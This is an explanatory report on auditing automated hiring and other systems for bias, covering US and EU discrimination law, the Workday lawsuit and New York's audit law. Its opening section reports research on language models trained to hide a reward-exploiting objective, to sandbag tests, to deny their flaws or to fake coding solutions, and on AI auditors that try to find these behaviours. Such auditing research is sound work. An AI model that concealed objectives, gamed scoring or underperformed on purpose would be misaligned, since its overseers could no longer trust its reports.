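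### Searching for an objective that someone planted

Researchers can test what auditors are able to find with different kinds of access by hiding something in a system. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams of researchers who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites another 2025 experiment, in which black-box access was not enough for auditors to identify models that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

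Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore reran it with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, they found it 42% of the time. The most useful tools were a search engine for the training data and methods for reading the model's internal calculations. The researchers had used the same game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

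AuditBench extended the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or quietly promoting itself. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses about what was wrong.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
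| Five tools for reading or altering the model's internals, average on the easiest models | 46.9% |
| Ordinary conversation on those same models | 40.2% |

The 58.0% came from black-box access, and on the models that researchers had trained hardest not to confess, the tools for examining internals made the agent slightly worse on average. This counts against a simple rule that deeper access gives better audits. In one case, a tool showed that a model's internal activity was related to the format of programming problems. The model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming tasks, so this was a good clue, but the agent did not work out what it meant. A more capable agent might have done so. AuditBench also did not give the agent any training data, which had been very useful in Anthropic's experiment.

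Extra information can even change what an audit measures. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had AI auditors invent situations that might tempt other models to cheat on coding tasks, and a panel of AI judges scored the cheating from 1 to 10. When the auditor could browse a real software project, the average score for one pair of auditor and model fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When the auditor could read records of the model's behaviour on an earlier test, scores rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise also appeared when the auditor read only a short summary of the earlier test, so it had apparently learned what kind of situation to create, but little about the model. Neither the project nor the records had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours studied. The exact figures are rough because most combinations had only 20 trials,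 but the changes in cheating scores are too large to ignore.

### Why a planted flaw is easier to find than the cause of a gap

The teams in these games were looking for something that definitely existed. The people who planted it knew what it was, when they added it and which training data produced it, so they could mark each answer right or wrong. The planted behaviours also came from narrow extra training, which, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops gradually.

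Nobody planted Millbrook's 15-point gap, so nobody there has a correct breakdown to check an audit against. If one auditor assigns 6 points to postcode and another assigns 10, both can be correct, because they have asked slightly different questions about the same four models. Success in the games is therefore good evidence that auditors with the right tools can find a hidden rule or objective, but weak evidence that they could divide responsibility for a disparity.

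An auditor can still use invented data to test one part of the system, the training program. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest giving it data in which, for example, Black applicants are more productive than white ones. Because the auditor made up the applicants, the auditor knows which ones the resulting model should prefer. If it still prefers white applicants, something is wrong with the training program.

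### Finding bias in a single hiring decision

Some auditors would rather know which applicants a system treated unfairly than which choice caused the overall gap. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) offers a way to find those applicants. The method changes one applicant's protected traits and their proxies to those of an advantaged group, keeps everything else the same, and runs the model again. It measures bias as the change in score and flags any decision that the change reverses.

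Barach reports that the method identifies biased decisions with a score of 0.963, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Flagging every member of a disadvantaged group scores 0.672. But a high figure is almost guaranteed, because the study defines a biased decision as one that flips when the protected traits are reset, then predicts those flips from how much the same reset changes the applicant's score. The result shows that large score changes tend to reverse decisions. The study had no independent evidence of which applicants had suffered discrimination.

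The test was also easy. Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system and trained the models for the study, giving them race directly and, in the main test, also sex and whether a person was over 40. The main dataset records whether people earned more than $50,000, not whether they were hired. Millbrook's model does not take race as an input. The method will find bias in many of Millbrook's decisions if the auditor lists postcode as a proxy, and in none otherwise.

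The choice of baseline is also a problem here. The method flagged 8.0% of decisions in the income data, but only 0.9% were rejections that would have become acceptances. The rest were acceptances that would have become rejections after the reset. The reset also lowered men's scores by 7.5 points on average, which is odd if it gives everyone the traits of an advantaged group. The most likely explanation is age, because the method treats people over 40 as disadvantaged, as American employment law does, but in income data they often earn more than younger people.

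For one rejected applicant, the method explained only part of the change in score. The model scored this person at 28.1, and the score rose about 38 points to 66.3 after the reset. The method attributed 9.8 of those points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, a total of 21.5, which leaves more than 16 unattributed. Barach calculates the individual shares with a simplified model that adds up the effects of each trait, while the real model combines them in a more complicated way, so the missing points are probably the same kind of joint effect as Millbrook's 8. An applicant told that being a woman lowered her score by 9.8 points would be getting a figure from the simplified model.

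Reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio from 0.08 to 0.45 for women and from 0.39 to 0.58 for non-white people. Barach reports that both ratios remain well below 0.8 and explains that inputs such as education and working hours also carry information about sex and race.

The method is more convincing for choosing which cases a person should look at again. Half of the applicants who counted as wrongly rejected in the study were in the 1% of decisions with the largest changes, though finding 80% of them meant reviewing 34% of all decisions. A reviewer who reads those files may find people who deserved an interview. To learn whether the target, the past data or the list of inputs had lowered their scores, the company would still have to change one of them and retrain the model.

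## What must be proved in law when nobody wrote the bias in?

An investigator who cannot tell how much each cause contributed to a disparity may still win a lawsuit, because courts rarely require that breakdown. If the law forbids only intentional discrimination, a case without a smoking gun usually fails. But if the law also forbids unjustified effects, unequal results can be enough to start a case, and the company then has to justify how it produced them.

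Suppose Millbrook also uses a model to decide which applicants for its call centre get an interview. The model uses a typing test, the length of each past job and the distance between home and office to predict who will stay at least a year. It has no protected characteristics among its inputs. Last year it recommended 300 of 500 white applicants (60%) and 90 of 200 Black applicants (45%). The impact ratio is 0.75, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 3,000.

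The main federal law on hiring is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A rejected Black applicant could bring either kind of claim under it.

### Proving that race was the reason

To win a claim of disparate treatment, she has to prove that Millbrook turned her down because of her race. When there is no direct evidence, American courts usually follow three steps from a 1973 Supreme Court case, *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*. First, she shows that she was qualified and that Millbrook rejected her and kept looking. Millbrook then gives a lawful reason. Finally, she must persuade the court that this reason is a pretext.

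The procedure works best against employers who lie, but Millbrook can truthfully answer that the model scored her at 41 and that nobody below 50 gets an interview. She would need evidence about the people who built the model, such as an email showing that a manager added commuting distance to keep Black applicants out.

### Proving an unjustified effect

The doctrine of disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded many Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the work well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a claim now has three steps.

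The applicant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery could not rely on the fact that the better jobs went mostly to white people, and had to identify the practice responsible. Millbrook's applicant can do this fairly easily by comparing the model's recommendations, because no recruiter has yet influenced them. She can name the whole model as the practice without showing how much of the gap comes from distance.

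The 1991 law also makes an exception when the elements of a decision cannot be separated for analysis, allowing the applicant to challenge the whole process as a single practice. Software may weaken this exception, which otherwise seems well suited to harm with scattered causes. Millbrook can rerun its model without distance in a few minutes, so its lawyers could argue that the elements are fully separable and that the applicant must identify which one caused the harm. If a court agreed, she would have to divide the harm among elements that produced it jointly, and any such division would be arbitrary.

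The employer, Millbrook, must then show that the model is job related and consistent with business necessity. It submits records showing that 80% of past employees who scored above 50 stayed a year, compared with 55% of those who scored below.

The applicant can still win if Millbrook refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves its purpose with less disparate impact. Her expert retrains the model without distance. The new model recommends 290 white applicants (58%) and 100 Black applicants (50%), which raises the ratio to 0.86. It is correct for 73 of every 100 past employees, compared with 74 for the original. The case may depend on whether that one-point difference matters. She also needs Millbrook's data to build the second model, and she can usually get it only by suing and asking the court to order disclosure.

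### Does existing law suit learned models?

The law professor Michael Selmi argued in *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law* (2021) that existing law is adequate because a model is one more selection device, like the written tests courts have judged since *Griggs*. The workers in that case needed to show only the results of an intelligence test, not how it produced its scores.

Barocas and Selbst were more pessimistic in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, mainly because of how an employer can justify using a model. Training finds whatever predicts the target, so any model that works comes with evidence that it is useful. If a court accepts that evidence, it may never ask whether the target was a good one or whether biased supervisors produced the records. Kim has argued elsewhere that a correlation should not be enough and that the employer should have to show the data and the model are sound.

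Selmi is more convincing on the first step, since a disparate impact is easier to show against a model than against a dozen recruiters, but Barocas and Selbst are more convincing on justification. Because of model multiplicity, an employer with a useful model may have had an equally useful one with a smaller gap between groups. This makes the third step, showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed, more important than either account suggests.

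Adequate rules also do little for people who never sue. There have been few lawsuits over hiring software so far, and experts cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, think one reason is that many applicants do not know when an employer has used it. Selmi's own earlier research also found that disparate-impact claims had seldom succeeded, except in challenges to written tests.

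### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. According to the order, the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.

That December, the department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which forbids discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The department's rules cover those it helps to fund, such as police forces. Private citizens had been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so the change mostly affected which cases the government itself would pursue.

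The largest change concerned jobs. On June 9, 2026, the department's legal advisers told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. Their opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026), keeps the three steps but makes each much harder for the applicant.

| Step | What Title VII requires | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
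|---|---|---|
| First showing | The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity | She must plead specific facts from the start, and rule out outside factors and the employer's other practices |
| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful; aptitude tests and background checks presumptively qualify |
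| Alternative | The applicant shows that the employer refuses a practice with less impact | The alternative must work equally well and cost no more, and the employer wins if this is reasonably debatable |

Under this reading Millbrook would almost certainly win. Predicting who will stay is a rational aim, and a model that is one point less accurate is not equally effective.

According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC had already stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, and an enforcement plan of June 4 formally put intentional discrimination first. The EEOC later voted to withdraw its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had warned employers that screening out people with records could have a disparate impact.

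The commission also voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026, to end annual reports on the demographics of companies' workers, as NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reported. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the race and sex of their workers each year, and the EEOC used the reports to guide some investigations, according to Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may promote stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate. The reports described employees, not applicants, so investigators could not use them to determine what a screening model did, but could use them to decide which companies to examine.

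### The case for making intent the test

The Office of Legal Counsel's main worry is that employers will discriminate to avoid being sued. Its leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam, and white firefighters scored higher than others. The city feared a disparate-impact claim and threw out the results, which denied promotions to people who had earned them. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose such a claim.

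The worry is serious because disparities are common. Heriot (2020), in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, argues that almost every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group. If so, a regulator can target almost any employer, and a cautious employer may adopt quotas. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent. It cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

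The Court did not explain its decision in *Griggs* in terms of hidden intent, and Title VII's wording on disparate impact refers to what a practice "causes" without mentioning motive. Still, the company's conduct gives the hidden-intent reading some support. Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced its new written test on the day Title VII took effect.

In a reply to the opinion, the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson say that it misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The three steps support their first point. A gap alone has never been enough for an employer to lose, because an employer that justifies its practice wins unless the applicant finds a better one.

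### What a search for intent would miss

An intent test would miss the kind of bias found in the American hospital model that ranked patients by cost. Title VII does not cover patients, but if an employer made the same mistake with a hiring model, it would probably win because its purpose would be rational and nobody would have meant to harm Black applicants. Stacey Young, a former senior attorney in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, said in JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) that "[d]iscriminatory outcomes don't always result from explicit animus."

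The opinion could also discourage companies from looking for bias. It treats even neutral actions as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance, so Millbrook might hesitate to replace its model with the one that has a ratio of 0.86. But it also treats a refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative as evidence of intent, so an employer with two equally effective models could worry about choosing either.

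Kim argued in 2017 that *Ricci* does not forbid an employer to audit and improve a model before using it. New Haven had taken something away from particular firefighters who had already sat an exam, whereas an employer that compares two models in advance has not yet promised anyone an interview. The distinction is sensible, but today's courts might not accept it. Employers now face a harder decision about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

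Stopping would be risky because the opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind judges. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend Title VII or remove private and state-law claims. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) describes a response in which former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, partly for that reason.

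Several states have moved the other way:

- California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They also make an employer's testing for bias relevant to a claim.
- New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, and these cover automated tools.
- An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating. It specifically bans zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.
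- A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

A national employer must comply with the laws of the strictest state where it hires, so these laws may matter more than the federal retreat. They do not help an applicant in a state without similar laws, who would have to rely on a private federal claim.

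### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private claim over hiring software is against a vendor, Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued the company in California in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform from 2017 onwards and that every employer turned him down. According to a May 2025 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, four others who joined the case say they made hundreds of applications, nearly all unsuccessful. Each says they were automatically rejected for at least one job whose requirements they met.

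According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the tools learned from biased data or copied employers' past discrimination. They have not produced a discriminatory rule. Workday denies the claim, saying that its technology looks only at qualifications and that it makes no hiring decisions.

That last point raised the question of whether a vendor can be liable at all, since Title VII mainly regulates employers. Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let this theory go ahead. If employers hand over a traditional hiring task, such as rejecting candidates, the company that performs it can be their agent even if it uses software to do so. A company that sells a spreadsheet is not an agent just because a recruiter sorts names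 in it. Lin assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, so the plaintiffs still have to prove that Workday's tools did more than sort applicants.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim. The plaintiffs had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). They had to allege a single policy that affected them all, and the use of Workday's recommendation system was enough. More than 15,000 people have since joined. The Justice Department's opinion does not affect this part of the case because it expressly excludes age claims, which come under a different statute.

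The latest substantive ruling came on June 22, 2026, and mostly favoured the plaintiffs. Lin held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there. If other judges agree, one state's law could apply to screening across the country. She also allowed a claim to proceed that the software can screen out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it through the right procedure, Claims Journal reported.

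### The evidence in the Workday case

To find evidence for their allegations, the plaintiffs have asked for Workday's bias audits, the data and analysis behind them, and customer data. But these records help only if the plaintiffs have the time and money to read them. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin noted that their lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers three months earlier but had not subpoenaed any of them. The lawyers also seemed to have left whole volumes of documents unopened for months.

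On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, which contain Workday's arguments rather than findings. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to enable and configure them. It says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

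Workday presents causation as the weak point of the plaintiffs' case. The company says that 112 of the employers involved had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, and that applicants report rejection or silence from both groups. This comparison is less damaging to the plaintiffs than it sounds, because most applications for popular jobs fail, and nearly everyone would report rejections from both groups even if the software reduced their chances.

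A better test would compare rates. Suppose employers without the features interview 6% of younger applicants and 5% of older ones, while employers with them interview 6% and 3%. The larger gap would suggest that the software contributed, provided the employers were otherwise alike. But nobody can calculate the gap without knowing applicants' ages, and data on the 15,000 who joined would not be enough, because all of them are over 40 and the comparison also requires younger applicants. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027.

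### The Apple Card complaint

A public accusation can also fail when an investigator gets the records. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although the couple filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar experience. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Apple and Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and published its report in March 2021.

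The department reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed witnesses and complainants, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It looked for both disparate treatment and disparate impact and found no violation. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results, and the bank could explain its decisions about the complainants. Spouses who share all their money may still have different credit records, for example if one holds the accounts and the other is only an authorised user. The department did criticise the bank for poor customer service and for explaining its decisions badly.

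The finding is strong evidence against a hidden rule about women. It is weaker evidence on whether women as a group got lower limits, because the comparison held credit characteristics constant. Suppose 200 couples share their money equally, but the husband holds the account in 150 couples and the wife in 50. A bank gives every account holder a limit of $10,000 and every authorised user $1,000.

average limit for husbands: (0.75 × $10,000) + (0.25 × $1,000) = $7,750
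average limit for wives: (0.25 × $10,000) + (0.75 × $1,000) = $3,250

Men and women with similar records get identical limits, so the bank passes. A critic could still ask whether the bank needs to treat authorised users so harshly. A law that prohibits only intentional discrimination would not address that question, which concerns justification and alternatives.

### Who has to prove what in Europe

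European Union law defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Intent is irrelevant, and the organisation can defend the practice only by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are "appropriate and necessary".

The burden of proof also shifts to the organisation earlier than in the United States. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the organisation must prove that it did not discriminate. The 60% and 45% figures at Millbrook might well be enough to create that presumption. Millbrook would then have to show that it needed to use commuting distance, and a model that performs nearly as well without it would count against the company. In the United States, the applicant has to find that model.

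The European Court of Justice dealt with an opaque system long before learned models, in a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss. Men there earned 6.85% more than women on average, and workers could not tell how the company calculated individual pay supplements. The court ruled that when a pay system completely lacks transparency, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate if women in a fairly large group earn less than men on average. Secrecy therefore works against the employer, which is nearly the opposite of what happens when an American plaintiff cannot isolate a cause.

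Claimants still need some facts to start with. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a software developer, without an interview. In 2012 the court held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a court hearing her claim could consider the company's refusal to tell her.

### Two decisions on Facebook job advertisements

Two equality bodies applied these ideas to Facebook in 2025. The campaign group Global Witness had placed job advertisements in several countries without asking Facebook to favour either sex, much as researchers had done in the United States. In the Netherlands, Facebook showed an advertisement for a receptionist almost entirely to women. In France, it showed advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and advertisements for childcare workers mostly to women.

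In February 2025 the Dutch human rights institute found that Meta had discriminated on grounds of sex in how it showed job ads. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion that October, finding that Meta's ad system discriminated indirectly. Neither body had to find code that mentioned women, because the skewed audiences created a presumption of discrimination that Meta, the only party with access to the system, did not rebut.

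Meta disagreed with the French decision. Neither decision is legally binding and neither body can impose a fine, so both carry less weight than a court judgment. They are still the clearest examples of cases succeeding on results alone when the company that holds the records must explain them.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act is a product-safety law that applies alongside discrimination law. Its list of high-risk uses includes targeting job advertisements, filtering job applications, scoring people's credit and deciding on public benefits. Providers of such systems must manage risks, examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the systems work and build in automatic logs. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions.

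Organisations that use the systems must also assign trained people to oversee them, monitor how they perform and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved. Public bodies and lenders must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role, and equality bodies can demand the documentation.

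Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, and a provider that has completed all its paperwork can still lose a discrimination case. The Act will mainly help by creating the kind of evidence that was missing in Barcelona, where nobody had logged the analysts' searches. But organisations that use a high-risk system have to keep its logs for only six months unless another law requires longer, and a rejected applicant may take longer than that to notice a pattern.

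## Which audits help when there is no single cause?

An audit can help people sooner than a lawsuit if it gets the company to fix the problem, which the company can sometimes do without knowing the cause. The best-known example is a test of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

In the 2018 Gender Shades study, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They had only black-box access, like any other customer. They collected photographs of members of parliament, fairly evenly mixed by gender and skin tone, and counted each product's mistakes. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's classified only 65.3% of them correctly, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames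 of controversy*.

The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017, about two months before naming the companies publicly. All three companies released new versions within seven months. In August 2018, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Gap between worst and best group's error rates, May 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 |
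|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |

IBM's product still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women, but the other two had nearly closed the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the companies had trained their software on too few darker and female faces, and the companies' own statements suggested the same. No outsider could check whether new photographs or a new training method had caused the improvement. The companies could fix the products anyway, because they controlled every part of them.

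IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that it influenced them. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and they may have been improving too.

The improvement was also limited to guessing someone's sex, which is a different task from recognising who they are. A later US government study of 189 facial recognition programs found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely, depending on the program, to wrongly match photographs of two different people when the faces were Asian or African American. IBM's effort to diversify its data also created a new problem, because the company took photographs from Flickr whose owners had never agreed to their use in facial recognition.

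Geiger and colleagues recount that some critics did not want facial recognition software to improve. These critics argued that police use it disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods, so greater accuracy could make surveillance of the same people more effective. Measuring error rates cannot resolve that objection. The Gender Shades team accepted that even flawless software could be abused, and said citizens should get to decide whether anyone uses it.

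In June 2020, during protests over racial equity, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its system for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it. Civil rights groups had been citing the audit in their campaigns, but the protests make it impossible to say how much the audit contributed to these decisions.

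### New York's compulsory bias audit

Gender Shades depended on researchers choosing to do the work and companies choosing to respond. New York City tried to make audits routine. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The requirement took effect in July 2023.

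The city's rules require the auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The rules do not require any figures for age or disability, and they set no minimum ratio. In one of the city's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.58 for white applicants. Local Law 144 would let an employer publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

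For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old.

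These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives a score, so they cannot tell a violation from an exemption. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

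### How a biased tool can get a clean report

The published reports looked reassuring because only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise employers not to publish unfavorable results. A published ratio of 0.7 could help an applicant sue, while the city's fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day. Suppose auditors test 100 tools and 40 have a ratio below 0.8. If employers publish only one of those 40 results and 30 of the other 60, 97% of the published reports will show a ratio of 0.8 or higher.

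An honest report can also miss a problem. The rules let a vendor pool data from several employers, which can hide disparities in particular jobs, as combined totals did at pymetrics. Using the median as the cutoff can also hide a disparity. If 50 of 100 people in each of two groups score above the median, the ratio of the groups' rates is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 from the first group and 5 from the second, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

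Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's main example, which has 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for the 17 Native American women. An auditor could omit that ratio, and every remaining one would be above 0.8. The exemption is statistically reasonable, since selecting one more of the 17 would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor must still report how many people in the group applied and what share the tool selected. But the exemption can keep small groups' ratios out of the results year after year. Employers used it to omit 20% of the impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

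The law would not require an audit of the age limits that iTutorGroup allegedly used, even though such limits are the most obvious kind of smoking gun. It applies only to tools in which a computer at least partly works out which inputs matter and how much, and a person allegedly wrote those limits by hand.

### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

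The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of their auditors, the data and how the companies posted the results. All 32 had already published an audit, so neither review could catch an employer that had hidden one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. This is a serious gap because applicants cannot complain about a tool they have never heard of. Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division,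 and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

Tougher enforcement would lead more employers to publish impact ratios on their websites, but an employer with a ratio of 0.75 could not learn from that number which of its decisions to reconsider.

### Audits of decisions and governance

In 2020 Raji and colleagues proposed a process for a company's own auditors to follow while a system is still in development. Each of its five stages produces documents.

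1. In scoping, the auditors review the intended use and assess its possible social effects.
2. In mapping, they identify the people who build the system and those it will affect.
3. In the collection stage, they gather standard descriptions of the data and the model, and check what is missing.
4. In testing, they try to make the system fail and rank the risks they find.
5. In reflection, they write a plan for reducing those risks, a history of the design decisions and a summary report.

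Internal auditors can question a target before it has affected anyone, and they do not have to negotiate for access. But they work for the company, so outsiders have little reason to trust a favourable result.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes an external check modelled on financial auditing. An independent auditor decides whether the system meets a published list of criteria and makes at least part of the result public. The auditor can test the system directly or examine the company's own tests, along with the policies and procedures behind them. At Millbrook, one criterion might be that somebody with the power to delay the launch had reviewed the impact ratios. The auditor would ask for the signed review and check that the reviewer had that power.

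Lam and colleagues prefer examining the company's evidence to running their own tests, partly because auditors may find it hard to judge their own tests impartially. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. They developed the method at BABL AI, which performs such audits, so they have a commercial interest in it. Smart Check performed poorly in its pilot despite careful preparation, which is a reason for caution about any audit that relies mainly on good procedures.

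Neither kind of audit has to cover whether an organisation should use the system at all. Evani Radiya-Dixit and Gina Neff included that question in their 2023 audit of facial recognition in British policing. Their criteria covered the technology and the law and ethics of its use, including whether police had complied with human rights law and consulted the communities affected. All three deployments they assessed failed. A perfectly accurate system could fail such an audit, so this kind of audit is a better response to the critics of Gender Shades than another measurement of error rates. But a police force could dispute the choice of criteria more easily than a count of mistakes.

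### A decision record for one hiring model

All of these audits would be easier if companies recorded their decisions as they made them. Millbrook's call-centre model, which predicts who will stay for a year, shows what a useful record might contain.

| Decision | What Millbrook would record | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Why it chose "stays a year", which other targets it considered, who decided and when | Whether another target would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap |
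| Past cases | Which employees' records it used, and that rejected applicants are missing | Whether past hiring decisions skewed the data |
| Inputs | Accuracy and impact ratio with and without each input | Whether each input is useful enough to justify its effect |
| Choice of model | The same two figures for every model it trained, including those it rejected | Whether it passed over an equally good model with a smaller gap |
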